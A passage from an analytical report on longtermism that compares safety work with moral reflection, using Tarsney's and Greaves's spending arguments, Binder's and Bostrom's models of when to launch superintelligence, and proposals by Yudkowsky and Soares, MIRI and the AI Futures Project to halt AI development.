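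Because of this uncertainty, a calculation in favour of another century of safety work would by then give people very little reason to keep waiting. The uncertainty doesn't prove that they should stop waiting, since the effect of reflection on risk is just as hard to estimate. But if someone had a more reliable reason to begin reflecting, such as a visible danger of lock-in, it would be sensible to act on that instead.

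Tarsney's main concern is instead that later events may cancel whatever people achieve now. A civilisation that survives this century might perish in the next, or another intelligent species might eventually replace one that died out. He compares $1 million spent on reducing existential risk with $1 million spent on public health in poor countries. On his conservative assumptions, if humanity spreads through space, the spending on existential risk does more good as long as such events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, they must happen less often than about once every 80 million years for that spending to do more good.

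Giving more favourable assumptions even a small chance of being true makes the spending on existential risk at least 160 billion times as valuable as the spending on public health. But Tarsney warns that nearly all of this advantage could depend on a combination of events with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. He concludes that the longtermist case survives, but perhaps only for people who tolerate fanaticism.

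The benefits of reflection also lie in the far future, so events that destroy civilisation would cancel them. Tarsney adds that later generations can undo changes in values and institutions fairly easily, or make the same changes themselves, whereas extinction is hard to reverse. This favours safety over reflection, except where reflection comes just before a lock-in that would preserve its results.

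### Present risks are not tiny

None of these difficulties is a good reason to neglect safety now. Tarsney cites an informal survey at a 2008 workshop on catastrophic risks, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. Most other estimates he mentions imply a risk of at least one in 10,000 per year. At that level, removing a thousandth of one year's risk is a reduction of one in ten million, a hundred times what is needed to justify a year's delay. An individual donor may still have only a tiny chance of making the difference, but so does a voter in an important election.

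The difficulties become serious much later. In the example where the remaining risk halves every century, each century's work reduces the risk by more than one in a million for the first 1,600 years. Someone could therefore reject fanaticism, distrust very fine estimates and still put safety first for a long time. They would only have to give up the claim that the same reasoning works at every later date.

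### When the best opportunities are gone

Greaves and Tarsney reach a similar conclusion about money. They say the usual argument for longtermism supports only a minimal version, which holds that philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing careers should do much more about the risks from new technologies. This might take less than 2% of the world's output. Expansive longtermism holds that the far future is decisive in nearly all choices, and would remain so for decades even if more than half of the world's output already went to improving it. Greaves and Tarsney find the arguments for this version much weaker. The fifth premise of the deferral argument goes further than expansive longtermism because it has no end date.

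How much the best opportunities matter depends on how quickly returns fall. Greaves and Tarsney assume that each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, and that the world now spends 0.001% of its output on reducing existential risk. The best level of spending is then about 0.25% of output if the next dollar spent there does ten times as much good as giving it to someone in extreme poverty, and about 71% if it does 10,000 times as much good. They report that longtermists disagree by at least this much, and that reasonable people could hold either view.

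The same assumption about returns supports giving reflection some money. Suppose safety work receives a hundred times as much funding as reflection, and the next dollar would still do ten times as much good in safety work as in reflection. The best division is then a thousand to one, so reflection's share should fall.

Greaves and Tarsney also describe a world that spends as much as it can on safety. Most people work on asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism, farms produce just enough rice and beans to feed them, and there is almost no healthcare, art or leisure. They find this somewhat less plausible than a future in which such specialised work soon reaches diminishing returns. After that, the best ways to reduce risk would be good government, a healthy economy and a free, well-educated population. Pursuing safety in this way would also prepare people to reflect.

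## Models of when to stop waiting, from Binder to Bostrom's 2026 paper

Sometimes the reason to stop waiting is that going ahead has become safer. Suppose a civilisation must eventually take an irreversible step, such as switching on the first superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything. The step carries a transition risk, a one-off chance of catastrophe. Waiting gives people time to reduce that risk, but background risk accumulates in the meantime.

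Binder published a minimal model of this trade-off in 2021. Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites it and builds more detailed models. None of these models is about moral reflection, but they show how to work out when a wait should end.

### Binder's condition

Suppose that the background risk is h per year, and that a successful step would end it. Let D be the transition risk if humanity takes the step after t years. Humanity has to survive both the wait and the step, so its chance of survival is

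S = e^(−ht) × (1 − D).

Each year of waiting lowers the first factor by a proportion h. It raises the second by a proportion −D′/(1 − D), where D′ is the yearly change in D, a negative number while the step is getting safer. Waiting helps as long as the gain is larger than the loss, so the best date comes when

−D′/(1 − D) = h.

As Bostrom puts it, the proportional rate of safety improvement then equals the background hazard, where "safety" means the chance that the step succeeds. Cutting the transition risk from 2% to 1.9% removes a twentieth of the danger but improves the chance of success by only about 0.1%.

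The following example is this report's own. The transition risk starts at 10% and shrinks continuously at a rate r of 5% a year. The condition then simplifies to D = h/(h + r), and the transition risk falls to that level after

t = (1/r) × ln(0.1 × (h + r)/h) years.

| Background risk per year | Best wait | Transition risk at that date | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 10% | 90% |
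| 0.1% | about 33 years | 2% | 94.9% |
| 0.01% | about 78 years | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| 0.001% | about 124 years | 0.02% | 99.9% |
| None | no end | no best date | approaches 100% |

People in a safer world should wait longer, because they lose less by waiting. Each tenfold cut in background risk adds about 46 years to the best wait. With no background risk and no other loss from delay, another year always helps, as in the puzzles without a best date. But even a tiny yearly loss makes the best wait finite. If each year of delay loses only a billionth of the future's value, as under Bostrom's exchange rate, the best wait is about 310 years.

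People don't have to find the exact date. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, any wait between 20 and 50 years gives humanity at least a 94.3% chance, compared with 94.9% at best. Waiting a century gives 90.4%, hardly better than going ahead at once. At that level of background risk, no amount of safety progress could justify waiting more than about 105 years, because humanity would by then have run a 10% background risk to avoid a 10% transition risk.

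The condition depends only on the current rate of progress, which can be misleading. If safety work stalled for five years just before a breakthrough, people who applied the condition during the lull would go ahead too soon.

Governments might also act too soon if several of them could make the transition. Suppose one cares only about its own survival and sees a 1% chance each year that a rival will destroy it. By the same formula, it would accept a transition risk of up to 17%, so it would go ahead at once in a world where humanity as a whole should wait 33 years. Endless postponement is more likely when one body controls the decision.

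### Bostrom's model for people now alive

Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people, for whom the main background danger is their own death. He thinks launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching with a failure risk of x raises life expectancy if

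(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% is worth taking. The result depends heavily on what medicine could achieve. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. They can expect the longest lives if they launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

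Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom's formula is almost the same as Binder's h/(h + r), but it uses a person's own chance of dying in place of humanity's. The table applies the formula to a range of cases.

| Risk if launched now | No safety progress | 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
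|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | now | now | now | now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | now | now | now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | now | now | 9 years | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | now | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | now | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |
| 99% | never | 36 years | 22 years | 16 years | 4.9 years | 2 years |

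Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is very fast, two years of work removes nearly all the danger, so there is little reason to wait longer. When it is very slow, people would die waiting for a small reduction in risk. Intermediate rates of progress favour the longest waits, mostly when the initial risk is high.

The only case in which people should never launch is when the risk is above 97% and safety work doesn't reduce it. At 99%, launching would cut people's average remaining life from 40 years to 14. This differs from the endless wait of the deferral argument, because people would be rejecting the launch as not worthwhile rather than postponing it.

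Other assumptions change the dates but not the general pattern. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the best wait is about nine years. If people also discount the future by 3% a year, the wait rises to about 15 years, because the extra centuries of life count for less while the danger of dying soon counts almost fully. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to about six years. Bostrom finds that people who are averse to risking their lives should wait somewhat longer. An effective treatment for ageing that did not need superintelligence would also lengthen the wait, since most people could then expect to live through it.

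### A date or a rule

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is probably after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system and use it to speed up their own work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and diminishing returns after that. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. He summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and sometimes finds it worth speeding up development to reach that stage sooner.

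He also models a case in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the remaining risk by a fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The average estimate of the risk before any test is 50%. Ignoring the progress between tests, a single pass would lower this to about 20% and a single failure would raise it to about 80%.

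The best plan is then a stopping rule, a condition for ending the wait that is fixed in advance. People launch soon if the system keeps passing tests and hold back if it keeps failing them. This handles uncertainty much better than a fixed date, provided that the decision-makers follow the results.

In a footnote, Bostrom describes how people might keep postponing a launch. Like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but hesitates at the edge, they may reach the launch date and decide "not today", then do the same at every new date. This can happen even without weakness of will. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to benefit from waiting a few decades, their successors will have the same reason to wait. Their reasoning resembles that of the donor who cared only about living people. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent such repeated delays, but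 he worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. A body that managed humanity's long reflection could easily be in that position.

### What the paper leaves out

Bostrom leaves the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may never exist, for future work. But the deferral argument rests on that perspective, so his short waits don't refute the argument. A case where the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year shows how much the perspective matters.

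| Whose future counts | Yearly cost of delay | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 2.5% chance of dying | about 9 years | 32% |
| All generations, with background risk | 0.1% chance of catastrophe | about 64 years | 1.9% |
| All generations, with no background risk | a billionth of the future | about 330 years | one in 50 million |

The first row uses Bostrom's formula and the others use Binder's. People who care only about those now alive should accept a 32% chance that everyone dies, because they can't wait for anything much better. Humanity as a whole can replace its members and has more time. Anyone who gives weight to both perspectives needs to decide how much each should count, which the models don't determine.

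Earlier economic models mostly took the impersonal perspective. According to Bostrom's summary, the economist Charles Jones argued that the value richer people place on safety can make it right to slow economic growth. Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, built on the same idea, implied that faster growth might instead improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening the time of perils, even if the risk rose at first. Jones later asked how long a society should run an AI system that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, so that delay in switching it off adds to the danger. The answer depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and people can accept far more risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

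In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom present an argument for haste while disowning the policy, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before one without the restriction. Bostrom states the restriction openly in the paper's subtitle and text, and denies that the analysis by itself supports any particular policy. But "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is still practical advice, and a reader could easily take it as his overall view.

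Haggstrom's objection about preferences seems stronger. Many living people want humanity to continue after their own deaths, but the model counts only how long they live and how good their lives are. Bostrom argues that the effects of concern for relatives and friends roughly cancel, since the young care about the old and the old about the young. But this covers only people who already exist. Haggstrom doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life.

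Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he suggests requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This would also be a stopping rule, but it would depend on what people think of the risk as well as on its size.

The model also treats death as the worst result of a failed launch. If superintelligence could instead leave many people alive in terrible conditions, a launch that raised their life expectancy might still be a bad gamble for them.

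### Two proposals to halt AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, proposes a treaty of "unlimited duration" that member states would review every three years. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its advanced AI hardware, and other states could still use sabotage or military force if it tried to build superintelligence.

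The preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", so the ban could presumably end if conditions changed, but no article specifies which change would be enough. The annotations explain that states can agree to stop without taking the extra, difficult step of agreeing on how AI development could eventually continue. This makes the treaty easier to start but harder to end, because changing its purpose requires an amendment, which a single member can block. If a hundred members each had an independent 99% chance of agreeing that it was time to lift the ban, the chance that all of them would agree is only 37%.

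Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* that the ban's monitoring regime can't and shouldn't last forever, and that humanity will need an "off-ramp". They favour using biotechnology to make some researchers much more intelligent. *Why would making humans smarter help?* describes people a step or two beyond Einstein in intelligence, who would no longer expect clever ideas to work when they don't. Given years or decades, such people might solve the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend.

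This comes close to a stopping rule. An independent body could test how well the researchers predicted the results of difficult projects, and let them proceed once their confidence proved reliable. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't set such a test or name anyone to apply it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both of them work, published a related proposal in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its halt lasts until AI development "can proceed safely", which could mean decades. Under MIRI's 2026 summary, the agreement is reviewed every three years, and amendments need the unanimous approval of an executive council, initially just the United States and China. Two governments could agree to end the halt more easily than a hundred could, but the summary doesn't define what level of risk would count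 as safe. A commenter on the forum version lists the lack of an exit plan among several objections that shouldn't decide whether to support the agreement. That seems reasonable if the immediate danger is as great as MIRI believes, though the need for an exit plan would grow with time.

In *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project recommends that the United States and China slow development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project calls this "Plan A" and does not present it as a forecast. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the extra decade as time to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios for *First look* that delay would give society more time to prepare.

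The main argument against a longer halt is that the agreement might collapse. In *Executive summary*, an outline of the plan, hardlyworking1 points out that the START nuclear treaties fell apart after thirty years. If a halt on AI did the same, the race would resume, perhaps in worse conditions. The risk of collapse then corresponds to the background risk in Binder's model.

Suppose a race carries a 50% chance of catastrophe whenever it happens. A careful launch is equally dangerous at first, but safety work reduces its risk continuously at 5% a year. If the agreement has a constant chance of collapse and would last 30 years on average, the two sides should plan to launch after about 18 years, or after about 36 if it would last a century on average. These figures are only illustrative, but they support the authors' view, quoted in hardlyworking1's outline, that a more stable agreement strengthens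 the case for the longer halt they call Plan S.

The year 2040 is a simple stopping rule, but the AI Futures Project's announcement doesn't say what anyone should do if the systems are still too dangerous by then. Plan S has no definite end either, and a co-author says in the comments that its description ends ambiguously. When a commenter asks why the plan leaves out making people more intelligent, the co-author answers that smarter people might just race faster, and lists other ways the world could become better prepared, such as improved public understanding. The commenter then makes a point very like the deferral argument, asking whether anyone should aim to build superintelligence "in a few decades" at all, since smarter and wiser successors could decide.

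A fixed end date guards against endless extension, but the deadline may arrive before people are prepared. Requiring safety first avoids that problem but could prolong the wait indefinitely. An agreement could combine the two by setting a tolerable level of risk and a way to measure it, and by expiring on a fixed date unless its members renewed it. Bostrom sees a natural version of this when a leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks a tightly enforced international ban is more likely to become permanent because development could not continue in any country.

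### When the models apply to reflection

Binder's condition does not determine when ordinary moral reflection should begin, because starting to think about the best future is not a single dangerous step like launching superintelligence. Reflection has no transition risk that waiting could reduce, and people can reflect while others work on safety.

The condition may apply if reflection requires a large institution. Suppose that a long reflection requires enforcing a worldwide ban on space settlement, and that setting this up carries a 1% risk of permanent tyranny. This risk falls continuously at 5% a year while humanity waits. If the long reflection would also remove a lock-in risk of 0.1% a year, humanity should begin at once. If it would remove only 0.01% a year, the best wait is about 32 years. People could still study the questions informally in the meantime.

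Reflection can also compete with safety work for people and money. In the example with a 33-year wait, suppose that reflecting throughout made transition risk fall by 4% a year instead of 5%. Humanity's best chance of survival would drop from 94.9% to 94.2%. Reflection would still be worth the effort if it raised the value of the future, given survival, by more than about 0.8%. The best plan may therefore give some of the effort to reflection during the wait.

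The models fit best when the irreversible step is acting on what people have concluded, for example by settling space or giving a powerful AI system permanent goals. Reflection then belongs in the waiting period and makes the step itself more valuable. If V is the value of a successful outcome, Binder's condition becomes

−D′/(1 − D) + V′/V = h,

where V′ is the yearly increase in that value. Suppose that reflection makes the outcome 0.05% better each year. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait before acting rises from about 33 years to about 46.

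Reflection can't make the future better than the best feasible one. Without that limit, an improvement of 0.1% or more every year would always make up for the background risk, and the wait before acting would never end. A civilisation that starts halfway to the limit and improves its prospects by 0.1% a year would reach it in about 700 years, after which more reflection would bring only more background risk.
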